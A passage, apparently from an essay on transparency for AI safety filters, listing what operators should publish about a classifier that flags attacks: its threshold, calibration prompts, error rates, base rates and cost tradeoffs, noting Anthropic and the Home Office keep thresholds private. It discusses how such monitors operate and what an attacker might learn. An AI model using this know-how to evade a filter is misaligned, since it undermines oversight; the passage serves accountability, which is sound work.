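- the threshold and the reason for it (2.5, to keep false alarms under 10,000 a day), and whether the team chose it before or after seeing the results;
- the source, date and number of the calibration prompts;
- both error rates, with the counts behind them, and the assumed base rate (69% of attacks caught and 0.6% of benign requests flagged, with one request in 1,000 harmful);
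- the realised rate on recent traffic and the date of the measurement;
- the range of thresholds over which each claim holds (the filter catches most attacks below 3.0, and one flag in ten is real only from 2.5 up);
- the damage from a missed attack, relative to a wrongful block, at which the chosen threshold makes sense (about 50 to one at 2.5);
- any change to the model, the prompts or the traffic since the measurement.

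Anthropic and the Home Office keep their thresholds private, and an attacker might learn something from them. They could still publish most of this list, because readers can learn a system's operating point from its false positive rate without learning the score at which it starts to block.
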